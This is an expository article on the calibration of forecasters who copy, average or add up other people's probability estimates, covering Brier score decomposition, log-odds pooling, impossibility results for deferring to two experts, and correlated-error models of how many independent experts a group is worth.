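# Calibration of Forecasters Who Defer to Peers or Published Estimates

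## Calibration and deference explained

Forecasters often take their probabilities, in whole or in part, from someone else. Suppose an editor asks a forecaster for the chance that a certain treaty will collapse within five years, and she answers 10% because she found a published estimate of 10%. This is pure deference, since she relied on another person's stated probability and not on the evidence behind it. If the source knows the subject, her answer is probably better than a guess would have been. But it adds no information to the published estimate, and readers who don't know where it came from may count it as a second opinion.

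### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities say they will. In an example from *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982), over a long run, it should rain on 30% of the days for which a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. A forecaster who gives high probabilities is overconfident if fewer of the events happen than those probabilities imply, and underconfident if more of them do.

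This definition doesn't depend on where the number came from, so the forecaster who copied her 10% can be well calibrated. If her source's estimates are well calibrated, hers will be too, as long as the ones she copies are representative of the rest.

Calibration alone is a weak test. The base rate is the share of cases in which an event happens, and a forecaster who knows that it rains on 20% of days can stay calibrated by saying 20% every morning. Such a forecast lacks sharpness, which is how far forecasts move away from the base rate towards 0 or 1. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, point out that sharpness is a property of the forecasts alone, while calibration depends on both forecasts and outcomes. They advise forecasters to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. In their simulation of 10,000 draws, a standard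 calibration check could not distinguish an ideal forecaster, who knew the current state of the atmosphere, from one who issued the same long-run distribution every time.

### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters minimise their expected score by stating what they believe.

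In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability, resolution and uncertainty are computed by grouping forecasts that have the same stated probability. For each group, f is the stated probability and d is the share of the group's events that happened, while b is the base rate across all groups. Reliability is the average of (f − d)² over all forecasts. It measures calibration error, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution is the average of (d − b)² over all forecasts, which is large when the groups differ in how often their events happen. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), which depends only on the events, not on the forecaster.

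Here are three imaginary forecasters who face the same twenty events, eight of which happen.

| Forecaster | Forecasts and outcomes | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 40% on all twenty; 8 happen | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Ben | 20% on ten, of which 2 happen; 60% on the other ten, of which 6 happen | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Cleo | 10% on the ten to which Ben gives 20%; 90% on the rest | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

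Ann states the base rate for every event. Her calibration is perfect, but her forecasts are almost useless to anyone deciding which of the twenty events to prepare for. Her score equals the uncertainty term, which is why *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) describes that term as the score of a "base rate judge". Cleo sorts the events exactly as well as Ben, but she exaggerates her probabilities so much that her score is worse than Ann's.

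Replacing Cleo's 10% and 90% with the frequencies that followed, 20% and 60%, fixes her calibration and makes her forecasts the same as Ben's. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* uses this substitution to derive both reliability and resolution. Reliability is the difference in Brier score between the issued forecast and its recalibrated version (0.25 − 0.20), and resolution is the difference between the base-rate forecast and the recalibrated one (0.24 − 0.20). Relabelling can't help Ann, because she has only one group. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert write in their notes on checking weather forecasts that reliability can be corrected statistically after the fact, but resolution cannot. Sharpness and resolution coincide only for a calibrated forecaster. Cleo's original forecasts are sharper than Ben's, because they lie further from the base rate, but they separate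 the events no better.

*Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026), a study of Italian football, found that a base-rate forecast was near-perfectly calibrated but barely distinguished one match from another. In the same test, a statistical model and the betting market were about equally well calibrated, but the market still performed better because its forecasts were sharper. A contest scored on calibration error alone would reward always stating the base rate. According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), this strategy does at least as well as honest, informative forecasting on every calibration measure known before that paper.

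Dawid's version of the calibration test is harder to pass because it lets an examiner choose which days to include, as long as the examiner decides before each outcome is known. For example, the examiner could include only days that follow a rainy day. If rain tends to follow rain, the base-rate forecaster fails on that subset, so passing every such test requires information about the weather beyond the base rate.

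Murphy's split also has limits. Analysts usually have to round forecasts into bins to compute it. Merkle and Hartman also note that when a tournament mixes subjects such as elections and epidemics, the base rate depends on which outcome the question writer happened to list first.

A forecaster who copies Ben's twenty numbers gets the same row of the table as Ben and the same Brier score. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the computer scientist Kevin Murphy tested AI forecasting agents on 200 questions from prediction markets and crowd forecasting platforms. One baseline, which only repeated the crowd's current estimate, scored 81.5 on a rescaled Brier score where 100 is perfect and always forecasting 50% earns 50. Murphy's own agent, which saw that estimate and could also search the web, scored 83.8, a lead too small to rule out chance.

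We can test whether a forecaster has added anything to a source by checking whether combining her forecasts with it improves on the source alone. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports such a test on a set of heavily traded market questions. The AI system was less accurate than the market price, but the best mixture of the two gave the AI about a third of the weight and was more accurate than either alone. A pure copy of the price would have added nothing to the mixture, however well it scored.

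### Odds and log odds

Adding someone's evidence to one's own is easier to understand in log odds than in probabilities. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 70% corresponds to odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33, and so to log odds of 0.85. On this scale 50% is 0, 30% is −0.85 and 10% is −2.20.

In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the event will happen divided by its probability if the event will not. When pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the logarithms of the ratios add. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives an example that starts from even odds. One clue counts 2 to 1 against a hypothesis, another 4 to 1 in favour, and a third 2 to 1 in favour. In log odds, the total is −0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69 = 1.39, which is odds of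 4 to 1, or 80%. Probabilities don't add this way. For example, a 4-to-1 clue raises a probability of 50% to 80%, but raises 95% only to 98.7%.

Independence does a lot of work here. Two newspapers that print the same wire report supply one likelihood ratio between them, not two.

### Copying, averaging and adding

Suppose now that a forecaster believes 70%, learns that a colleague believes 80%, and knows that both of them started from 50% before they saw any evidence. She can do three quite different things with the colleague's number:

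- **Copy it** and say 80%.
- **Average it** with her own and say 75%.
- **Add it** as evidence. Her 0.85 plus the colleague's 1.39 gives log odds of 2.23, which is 90%.

Averaging two probabilities always gives a result within the range between them, but adding their log odds can give one outside it. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, call this effect synergy and defend it as rational in some cases. If p and q are the two probabilities, their rule gives pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)). They offer it as a shortcut for full Bayesian updating, in which a forecaster treats "my colleague says 80%" as evidence and estimates how probable that report would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not. Few people have such likelihoods ready for everyone they might meet.

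How a forecaster uses a colleague's estimate can change even the direction of her update. If she is at 95% and copies the colleague's 80%, or averages it with her own estimate, her forecast falls. If she adds it to her own evidence, her forecast rises to nearly 99%, because 80% is still evidence in favour. The right response depends mostly on how much evidence the two forecasters share, and each response harms calibration in a different way when misapplied.

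Adding also requires a starting probability, the one held before counting any expert's evidence. If everyone's starting probability for the treaty's collapse was 1%, the published 10% means the author has found strong evidence that it will collapse, worth +2.40 in log odds. If the starting probability was 50%, the same 10% is evidence against collapse, worth −2.20 in log odds. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, handle this by multiplying the two opinions, then dividing out the other person's starting opinion.

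They illustrate the gain from multiplying opinions instead of averaging them with a coin of unknown bias. Two friends each flip it 20 times in private; one gets 5 heads and the other 15. Averaging their opinions about the bias produces a curve with two humps, as if the coin were heavily biased toward either tails or heads. Multiplying produces the opinion either friend would hold after seeing all 40 flips, 20 of them heads. This works because the flips are independent once the bias is fixed.

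Pettigrew and Weisberg also use the philosopher Ned Hall's distinction between two kinds of expertise. People with database expertise deserve deference because they have evidence that others lack. People with analyst expertise have no new evidence, but deserve deference because they interpret the same data better.

### Independent impressions

A forecaster who defers can still keep track of what she would have said alone. *Independent impressions* (Aird, 2021) defines an independent impression as what a person would believe without updating on whether others agree. An all-things-considered view includes that update. If the forecaster's own reading of the treaty suggests 25%, and she moves to 15% after seeing the published 10%, her independent impression is 25% and her all-things-considered view is 15%. Aird recommends basing decisions on the all-things-considered view but feeling free to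 report the independent impression, as long as one says which it is.

An independent impression may draw on other people's arguments, but not on the bare fact that they hold a view. This distinction is harder to maintain than it looks. *Independent impression*, an encyclopedia entry on the term's history, reports that the economist Robin Hanson worried about whether a fact someone looked up recently, or vaguely remembers looking up long ago, counts as an impression or a borrowed belief. Commenters on Aird's essay expect the two to blend over time. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* adds that a technical argument can serve as an excuse to trust the person who makes it. The post asks people to say whom they defer to and how. In one of its model answers, someone defers on structure but not inputs, putting her own numbers into another researcher's framework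 without checking its assumptions.

A forecaster can defer to a single peer, the median of a crowd, a market price, a survey result or the output of a model. These sources differ in what a forecaster can find out about them. A peer can explain her reasons, but a survey median comes without any, and some respondents may have deferred to others. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, found that the meaning of a market price varies with the subject. Le studied 353 million trades on two exchanges where a contract pays a dollar if an event happens, so people read a price of 70 cents as a 70% chance. On Kalshi, one of the two exchanges, a political contract at 70 cents a week before its resolution corresponded to a chance of about 83%. Weather prices in the last two days before resolution erred the other way and were too extreme.

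Forecasters can also learn from a model's probabilities and then work without it. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancer. They practised with a classifier that was right 94% of the time, and then worked alone. Novices who had seen the classifier's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy, became better calibrated, and their reliability term fell from 0.063 to about 0.04. Novices who had seen properly calibrated, and therefore more extreme, probabilities did not improve. The group that improved seems mainly to have learned to be less confident, since it gained no clear advantage in telling the cells apart.

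### Why one event cannot test calibration

Calibration is a property of a long run of resolved forecasts. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) explain in *Calibration of Probabilities* that a 70% judgment is not invalidated when the proposition turns out to be false, but that something is wrong if someone assigns 70% to 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 are true.

Between one and 10,000 forecasts, evidence about calibration builds slowly, especially for small probabilities. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of twenty independent events and is calibrated, there is a 12% chance that none of them happen. If the true probability is 5%, half her forecast, that chance is 36%. Twenty forecasts therefore barely distinguish the two cases. Even with a hundred, the observed frequency has a standard error of three percentage points. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* likewise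 notes that it often takes 100 or more trials to estimate one person's miscalibration.

There is no outcome to compare with a forecast of an unresolved event, such as the collapse of the treaty or a catastrophe from AI. The forecaster's confidence in her own calibration is no substitute, because Dawid proved that anyone whose probabilities obey the axioms, and who learns each outcome before making the next forecast, must expect to be well calibrated, whatever the record so far. The remaining evidence is her record on other questions, or her source's record if she copied the forecast. Such a record can mislead when the subject changes. In Le's markets, a correction fitted to political prices would push short-range weather prices, which are already too extreme, further from the truth.

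## What copying, averaging and adding up do to calibration

Copying, averaging and adding up can each produce calibrated forecasts, but under different conditions. Averaging good sources with separate evidence makes a forecaster underconfident, while adding up sources who used the same evidence makes a forecaster overconfident. Copying can produce either error, depending on when and why the forecaster consulted the source.

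### Copying

A forecaster who copies a calibrated source stays calibrated only if the estimates she copies are representative of all the source's estimates. Suppose a risk analyst gives each of 100 events a 10% chance. Eighty are routine, and 4 of those happen. The other twenty are unusual, perhaps because a government has just changed, and 6 of those happen. The analyst is perfectly calibrated, because 10 of the 100 events happen. But if a journalist forecasts the routine events herself and copies the analyst only on the unusual ones, 30% of the events for which she copied a 10% estimate will happen.

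The journalist's reason for looking up the forecast is evidence that the analyst didn't use. She is like Dawid's examiner, who chooses the test days before knowing the outcomes, and the analyst's forecasts are miscalibrated on the days she chooses. If she looks up only the scares that circulate on social media, and most come to nothing, 10% will instead be too high.

Copying old estimates causes a more predictable error. Suppose that four years ago a geologist gave a volcano a 10% chance of erupting within eight years, and it hasn't erupted yet. If the risk stays the same over time (a constant hazard), the chance of eight quiet years was 0.9, so the chance of four quiet years is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.95. That leaves about a 5% chance of an eruption before the deadline, so a forecaster who still copies the 10% gives a figure about twice as high as it should be. Under the same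 assumption, a 90% chance over eight years falls to 68% after four quiet ones.

These figures assume a constant hazard. Suppose instead the geologist thought there was a one-in-five chance that magma was rising, with an even chance of an eruption within eight years if it was and no chance if it wasn't. Four quiet years would then also make it less likely that magma is rising, so the estimate would fall slightly further, to 4.4%. If a treaty has a 10% chance of lapsing but can lapse only on its renewal date, in the eighth year, the first four years provide no evidence about the renewal, and the estimate stays at 10%. If the geologist meant a 10% chance in *any* eight-year period, rather than in one with a fixed end, a constant hazard keeps that figure right for the next eight years. News since publication may also raise or lower the correct estimate.

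### Averaging

Suppose an event has a starting probability of one half, and two calibrated sources each always forecast either 70% or 30%. Their evidence is separate, meaning that once we know whether the event happened, knowing one source's forecast doesn't help us predict the other's.

Each source gives a forecast of 70% for 70% of the events that happen and 30% of those that don't. Both therefore forecast 70% for 49% of the events that happen and 9% of those that don't. When both forecast 70%, the event happens 49 times for every 9 times it doesn't, or 84% of the time, so their average of 70% is too low. When both forecast 30%, the event happens 16% of the time, so their average of 30% is too high.

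Statisticians call a weighted average of probabilities a linear pool. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) shows that if the sources are calibrated and sometimes differ, and at least two of them get some weight, the linear pool is always uncalibrated and lacks sharpness.

A short calculation shows why it can't be calibrated. Let A and B be the two sources' probabilities, let Y be the outcome (1 or 0), and let M = wA + (1 − w)B be their average, with w strictly between 0 and 1. For any calibrated forecast F, the mean of F × Y equals the mean of F², because a share F of the events with forecast F happen. Since A and B are both calibrated,

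mean(M × Y) = w · mean(A²) + (1 − w) · mean(B²)

Multiplying out M² gives

mean(M²) = w · mean(A²) + (1 − w) · mean(B²) − w(1 − w) · mean((A − B)²)

If M were calibrated, these two quantities would be equal. They differ by w(1 − w) times the mean squared difference between the sources, which is zero only if the sources always agree.

The calculation also implies that the average is underconfident. Mean(M × Y) is larger than mean(M²), while M and Y have the same overall mean, so outcomes must on the whole be higher than M when M is high and lower when M is low. For given weights, the discrepancy grows with the squared difference between the sources.

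*Combining predictive distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2013) extends the theorem to forecasts of quantities such as tomorrow's maximum temperature, where each source gives a probability distribution. The average of several calibrated distributions is too spread out, so outcomes land near its middle too often. Weather forecasters had already noticed this, and some narrowed each distribution before averaging. One group's estimates of the best narrowing factor ranged from 0.65 to 1.03, where 1 means no change. For yes-or-no events, Ranjan and Gneiting instead adjust the average using a curve fitted to past forecasts. Where the average is underconfident, the curve moves it towards 0 or 1, which is a form of extremizing.

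Gneiting and Ranjan argue that averaging has nonetheless worked well for so long because real forecasts are often overconfident, and the extra spread from averaging corrects them. Suppose we change the example so that each source exaggerates, saying 84% when her evidence supports 70%, and 16% when it supports 30%. Each source alone is badly overconfident, but their average is perfectly calibrated. When both say 84%, the event happens 84% of the time, and when they split, the average is 50% and the event happens half the time.

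The direction of the error depends on both the method and the sources. A forecaster who averages well-calibrated experts should expect to be underconfident. If the experts are overconfident, their average may be about right, but it may still be overconfident if they exaggerate a lot or share most of their evidence.

### Adding up

To get from 70% and 70% to 84%, a forecaster has to treat the two probabilities as evidence. Weatherson (2021), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, derives the rule for doing this from two assumptions. The forecaster would adopt either expert's probability if she heard only that one, and the experts' evidence is independent once the outcome is fixed. Easwaran and colleagues had already reached a more general version. Call the starting probability r and the experts' probabilities y and z. In terms of odds, the derivation takes three steps:

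1. On hearing only the first expert, the forecaster moves from odds of r/(1 − r) to odds of y/(1 − y). The likelihood ratio of that expert's report must therefore be [y/(1 − y)] × [(1 − r)/r].
2. For the same reason, the likelihood ratio of the second expert's report is [z/(1 − z)] × [(1 − r)/r].
3. Because the evidence is independent given the outcome, she multiplies the starting odds by both ratios. The starting odds cancel one of the two (1 − r)/r factors, which leaves [y/(1 − y)] × [z/(1 − z)] × [(1 − r)/r].

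Turning these odds back into a probability gives

yz(1 − r) / (yz(1 − r) + (1 − y)(1 − z)r)

To combine two experts' forecasts, the forecaster adds their log odds and subtracts the log odds of the starting probability r once, because both forecasts already include it and it should count only once. With n experts, the forecaster subtracts it n − 1 times. If r is one half, its log odds are zero, so the forecaster just adds the experts' log odds.

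Copying is a special case of the formula. If the forecaster is the first "expert" and has no evidence beyond the starting probability, then y = r and the formula returns z, the other person's number. Copying is the right response to a source who knows everything the forecaster knows and more.

Weatherson illustrates the formula with marbles. Carmen has an urn of 25 white and 25 black marbles and secretly marks one. She puts the marked marble in a jar with nine others drawn at random and shows the jar to Ivy, who counts the colours. If seven of the ten are white, Ivy's probability that the marked marble is white is 70%. Carmen then returns the nine unmarked marbles to the urn, draws nine new ones, and shows the new jar to Zack. Someone who hears both probabilities can work out how many white marbles each expert saw. If both experts say 70%, that person's probability that the marked marble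 is white should be 84%, which follows simply from updating on the contents of the two jars.

The starting probability can matter more than the experts' estimates. Easwaran and colleagues describe three people who agree on 70%. Two of them then collect more evidence separately, and both return with 80%. The third should move to 87%. If she used 50% as the starting probability instead of the shared 70%, she would get 94%, because she would be counting the original evidence twice.

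The difference is very large for rare events. Like the published 10% for the treaty, two experts' reports of 10% are evidence for the event if everyone started from 1%, and against it if everyone started from 50%. If the experts' evidence is separate, the formula gives 55% in the first case and 1.2% in the second. The average is 10% in both cases, which is far too low in the first and far too high in the second. The two reports alone don't show which case applies.

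Adding up produces overconfident forecasts when the evidence isn't separate. If Carmen shows Zack the same jar that she showed Ivy, his 70% adds nothing to hers, and the right answer is still 70%. A forecaster who applies the formula anyway will say 84% for events that happen 70% of the time. The error grows quickly with the number of copies. If five forecasters all repeat one 70% estimate and are counted as independent, the formula gives odds of (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, which is nearly 99%. When the jars have some marbles in common, the right answer lies between the answer for identical jars and the answer for separate ones.

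The table compares the three methods using the same pair of sources who say 70% or 30%, both when the sources have separate evidence and when they have the same evidence. Reliability is the calibration error defined earlier, and lower is better in every column.

| Method | Reliability, separate evidence | Brier score, separate evidence | Reliability, same evidence | Brier score, same evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
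| Copy one source | 0 | 0.210 | 0 | 0.210 |
| Average both | 0.012 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.210 |
| Add up both | 0 | 0.181 | 0.021 | 0.231 |

When the sources have separate evidence, the uncalibrated average gets a better Brier score than the calibrated copy, because it distinguishes cases where the sources agree from cases where they split. The average is therefore the better choice for anyone who cares about accuracy. Of the three methods, adding up does best when the evidence is separate and worst when it is the same. Averaging is never the worst here, so it is a reasonable choice for a forecaster who can't find out how her sources are related.

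Forecasters with separate evidence can also lose their independence by talking. In another of Easwaran and colleagues' examples, one forecaster is at 80% and two others are at 60%, all from separate evidence and a starting probability of one half. The two at 60% meet, add up their evidence and both move to 69%. If the first forecaster adds both of these 69%s to her own 80%, she gets 95%, as if she had met four people at 60% instead of two. The right answer is 90%, which she can reach by giving each of the two half weight, but only if she knows that they have met.

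Repeated meetings cause the same problem. *Pooling, Products, and Priors*, an earlier version of Pettigrew and Weisberg's 2024 paper, describes two investigators who each flip a coin in private, add up their opinions, go away to flip it some more, and then add up again. At the second meeting, both opinions contain all the flips from the first round, so those flips count twice. The investigators can correct for this by dividing out what they shared last time, but they have to remember it, and Pettigrew and Weisberg are unsure whether that is too much to ask.

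Adding up can also produce underconfident forecasts. The formula assumes that the evidence is independent *given the outcome*, and evidence from unrelated sources may not be. Gneiting and Ranjan describe an event whose probability depends on the sum of two unrelated quantities, where one forecaster sees only the first quantity and another sees only the second. If both quantities are normally distributed with variance 1, each forecaster can correctly say 70% when someone who saw both quantities would say 93%. Adding up gives only 84%. The two quantities are unrelated until we know the outcome. If the event happened even though the first was low, the second was probably high.

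### Deferring to two experts at once

A forecaster whose beliefs obey the probability axioms cannot combine the methods by copying an expert when she hears from only one and averaging when she hears from two.

The earliest version of this result comes from Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995), in *Coherent combination of experts' opinions*. They define an expert, for you, as someone who shares your view of the world but knows more, so that you would adopt her opinion if she told you what it was. Dawid and colleagues found that in a linear pool of such experts, the weights can't all be positive. Gallow (2018), in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, gives a simple version with two weather forecasters, Al and Bert. Call their probabilities of rain A and B. The listener would like all of the following to hold:

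- She isn't certain that A and B will be equal.
- If she learns only that Al says a, her probability of rain is a.
- If she learns only that Bert says b, her probability of rain is b.
- If she learns both, her probability is αa + βb, where α and β are fixed positive weights that sum to 1.

Suppose she has heard only Al's forecast, a. Her probability of rain is then a, which must equal the probability she expects to have after hearing Bert. That expected probability is αa + βE[B | A = a], where E[B | A = a] is the forecast she expects from Bert given Al's. The two are equal only if E[B | A = a] = a, so whatever Al says, she must expect Bert's forecast to equal Al's on average. By the same reasoning, whatever Bert says, she must expect Al's forecast to equal Bert's on average.

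The first of these expectations implies that E[AB] = E[A²], and the second that E[AB] = E[B²]. The expected squared difference between the forecasts is therefore

E[(A − B)²] = E[A²] − 2E[AB] + E[B²] = 0

A squared difference can average zero only if it is always zero, so she must be certain that Al and Bert will agree. This contradicts the first item on her list.

The blog post *How to serve two epistemic masters* (2019) explains the result without algebra. Suppose Al gives an unusually low forecast, such as 1%. Bert might disagree, and his forecast can be much further above 1% than below it. A listener who plans to average the two forecasts must therefore expect to end up above 1%. But if she defers to Al, her forecast should be exactly 1% now.

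Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem leads to the same conclusion. A listener who met all of Gallow's conditions would regard Al, Bert and their average as calibrated, and the theorem rules this out unless Al and Bert always agree.

Letting the weights vary with the forecasts doesn't solve the problem in general. Gallow imagines a friend who saw this morning's forecasts and remembers that Al and Bert both said 1/3, but not whether each meant the chance of rain or of shine. Each forecast of rain is therefore 1/3 or 2/3. Gallow fills in the probabilities of the four combinations and finds that the contradiction appears even if the listener has no rule for disagreements, as long as she would believe 1/3 if both said 1/3 and 2/3 if both said 2/3.

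### Ways out

The listener in Gallow's example must therefore either stop matching each expert individually or stop accepting the experts' number when they agree. Gallow finds the second option implausible and takes the first, in one of two forms.

A forecaster can average two experts without deferring to either one alone. Gallow gives a set of probabilities for the forgetful friend's case under which she averages Al and Bert with equal weights. If she hears only that Al says 1/3, her probability is 5/12, which is closer to one half than Al's. She is in effect treating each expert as overconfident, and overconfident sources are the ones for which averaging can be calibrated.

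In the other form, she ranks the experts and lets Al's opinion override Bert's whenever they differ. She can then match Al exactly, but she uses Bert's opinion only as evidence of what Al thinks. In Gallow's numerical example, Bert's forecast tells her nothing about Al's, so hearing only Bert's forecast leaves her probability at one half.

Weatherson takes the option that Gallow rejects. In the marble example, a listener who hears 70% from both Ivy and Zack should believe 84% rather than 70%, even though she would have copied either of them alone. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove more generally that if the listener and two experts begin with the same probabilities, and the experts' evidence is independent given the outcome, she can adopt either expert's probability when she hears only that one and add up their evidence when she hears both. In the forgetful friend's case, two reports of 1/3 would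 then lower the listener's probability from 1/2 to 1/5.

This seems the better diagnosis when the experts have separate evidence. Gallow's reluctance makes more sense when they have read the same reports, since their agreement then adds little. But experts who also interpreted those reports in the same way would seldom disagree, and the conflict arises only if disagreement is possible.

Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in a paper also called *How to serve two epistemic masters*, show that the problem with ordinary averages extends to every rule that gives a forecast strictly between two experts' forecasts when they differ and matches them when they agree, provided that each expert has only finitely many possible forecasts. Geometric averaging is one such rule.

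They illustrate it with a parent who wants to know whether a child's cookie had a peanut filling. One teacher, Dan, remembers only the cookie's colour and will say 40% or 60%. The other, Eve, remembers only its shape and will say 30% or 70%. Suppose the parent hears 30% from Eve. Whatever Dan says will be higher, so any rule that puts the parent between the two teachers will leave the parent above 30%. The parent therefore can't be at 30% now, and so can't match Eve. Wroński and Gyenis find it troubling that whether we can trust one expert depends on the range of numbers another might give.

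They consider several ways around the problem, the first of which is to settle for approximate trust. In one example, Al says 20% or 80%, Bert says 40% or 60%, and the listener gives Al a weight of 0.4 and Bert 0.6. She can match Bert exactly while staying within about 13 percentage points of Al. If she hears only Al's 20%, she believes 33%. In another example, the experts disagree in only 4% of cases, and she matches one exactly and the other to within 0.2 percentage points. The impossibility therefore has little practical importance for experts who nearly always agree.

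Easwaran and colleagues' simplest rule instead multiplies the experts' odds, which lets the parent match both teachers. If Dan says 40% and Eve says 30%, the parent goes to 22%, which is below both. But Wroński and Gyenis also find a case where multiplying fails and averaging doesn't. If one expert always says 70% or 80% and another always says 60% or 90%, a listener who multiplies can't match the first expert, because the product is above 80% whenever she says 80%.

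This failure comes from using a starting probability of one half. Anyone who would copy an expert who always says 70% or 80% must already hold a probability between those two numbers. Suppose it is 75%, and each expert's two forecasts are equally likely. The full formula then combines forecasts of 80% and 60% into 67%, and forecasts of 80% and 90% into 92%. Weighted by how likely each is, these results average exactly 80%, so including the starting probability removes the counterexample.

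Finally, Wroński and Gyenis try a richer framework that treats an expert's having a certain probability as an event with its own probability. They find that it permits almost any answer unless one adds assumptions about how the experts are related. In one case, two fully trusted experts both say 80% and the listener ends up at 50%.

A game with the same numbers shows how this can happen. Someone hides a ball in one of four boxes. The chance is 3/8 each for boxes 1 and 4 and 1/8 each for boxes 2 and 3. Two experts estimate the probability that the ball is not in box 3, which starts at 87.5%. One learns that box 4 is empty, the other learns that box 1 is empty, and each lowers the estimate to 80%. Together, their findings leave only boxes 2 and 3, which are equally likely, so the correct probability is 50%. Averaging gives 80%, and the formula for independent evidence gives 70%. Both are too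 high because the two findings aren't independent given the outcome.

The 2019 blog post concludes that a person can defer to two sources of probability if she is flexible about how she combines them. In its example, the sources are today's objective chance of rain tomorrow and the probability of rain she will have tomorrow. Suppose the chance is 80%. If she will be certain of rain tomorrow because she has looked out of the window and seen it, that certainty overrides the 80%. If she will be at 60% only because she hasn't looked, the 80% overrides her 60%. No fixed weights would give both answers, but each is obvious once we know what the probabilities are based on.

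Weatherson thinks this approach may not work for experts who know exactly what their colleagues think and still disagree. Real experts often do this, but in models like the marble example, experts who start from the same probabilities and know each other's current ones must end up agreeing. Weatherson suspects that it can't be rational to be disposed to defer to both of two experts who disagree in this way, and leaves open what a listener should do instead.

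## Models of shared information among experts

Most experts share some of their evidence but not all of it. Copying one expert's forecast therefore ignores evidence that only the others have, while treating all the forecasts as independent counts the shared evidence more than once. Combining the forecasts correctly requires a model of which evidence the experts share.

### Correlated errors

The simplest model describes shared information with a single number. Suppose that n experts estimate the same quantity, their errors average zero and have the same variance σ², and any two experts' errors have correlation ρ. This happens, for example, if each error has a common part, perhaps from a survey that everyone used, and a part specific to that expert. Then ρ is the common part's share of the variance.

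The error of the experts' average has variance

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

With independent errors the variance would be σ²/n. The effective number of experts is the number of independent experts whose average would be equally accurate:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0.2, 100 experts count as 100/20.8, or about 4.8, independent experts. Adding more experts hardly helps, because their separate errors cancel out in a large group but the common error stays. When ρ is positive, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 5 here.

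| Number of experts | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.57 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 5.26 | 3.57 | 1.82 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 9.17 | 4.81 | 1.98 | 1.25 |
| Upper limit | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and described the upper limits as "remarkably low". Because this result surprised people, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, set out to explain why one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

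The ρ in these formulas is the correlation between experts' errors, not between their forecasts. Two excellent weather forecasters agree on most days because they are both right. Cooke (2025) notes in *Wisdom or Madness* that all forecasts of a volcanic eruption's volume in cubic metres will be large, but we can't infer from this whether the experts make the same mistakes.

Experts' errors could in principle be negatively correlated, so that one expert's mistakes offset another's. Two experts whose errors had a correlation of −0.5 would count as four independent experts. Armstrong (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, calls negative correlation ideal but rare, since forecasts are almost always positively correlated, and often highly so.

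In a large group, low correlation between members' errors can matter more than individual skill. Suppose a bank can hire economists from one school, whose errors have variance 1 and correlation 0.5, or from another, whose errors have variance 2 and correlation 0.1. If the bank hires only one economist, the first school is better. With five from either school, the average forecasts are about equally good, with error variances of 0.60 for the first school and 0.56 for the second. With twenty, the second school's average is much more accurate, with an error variance of 0.29 against 0.53. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* derives the best mix of types and similarly finds that the most accurate type should be the majority in a small group, but the type whose members have the least covariance with each other should dominate a large one.

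### From the effective number to a probability

One can also use the effective number to combine probabilities. Suppose all the experts start from the same probability that an event will happen. Each then sees a signal whose mean is higher by d if the event will happen. The errors in the signals are normally distributed with variance σ² and correlation ρ, whether or not the event happens.

1. Let x be one expert's signal and c the midpoint between its two possible averages. For normal errors, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is (d/σ²) × (x − c). An expert who updates correctly shifts her log odds by this amount.
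2. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, show that when all the variances are equal and all the correlations are equal, the best weighted average gives everyone equal weight. With normal errors, the average signal therefore contains everything the signals reveal about the event. Its error variance is σ² divided by the effective number.
3. Putting the average signal and its variance into the formula from step 1 gives the effective number times (d/σ²) × (average x − c). The last part of this is just the experts' average shift in log odds.

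The result is

right log odds = starting log odds + effective number × average shift

Adding the experts' shifts in log odds as if the experts were independent gives n times the average shift, which is too large by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Averaging their log odds gives only the average shift, which is too small by a factor equal to the effective number of experts.

For example, suppose five experts start from 50% and all arrive at 70%, and ρ is 0.5. They count as 1.67 independent experts, so the right combined log odds are 1.67 × 0.85, or about 1.41, which is a probability of 80%. Adding the five experts' log odds would give 98.6%, and averaging them would give 70%.

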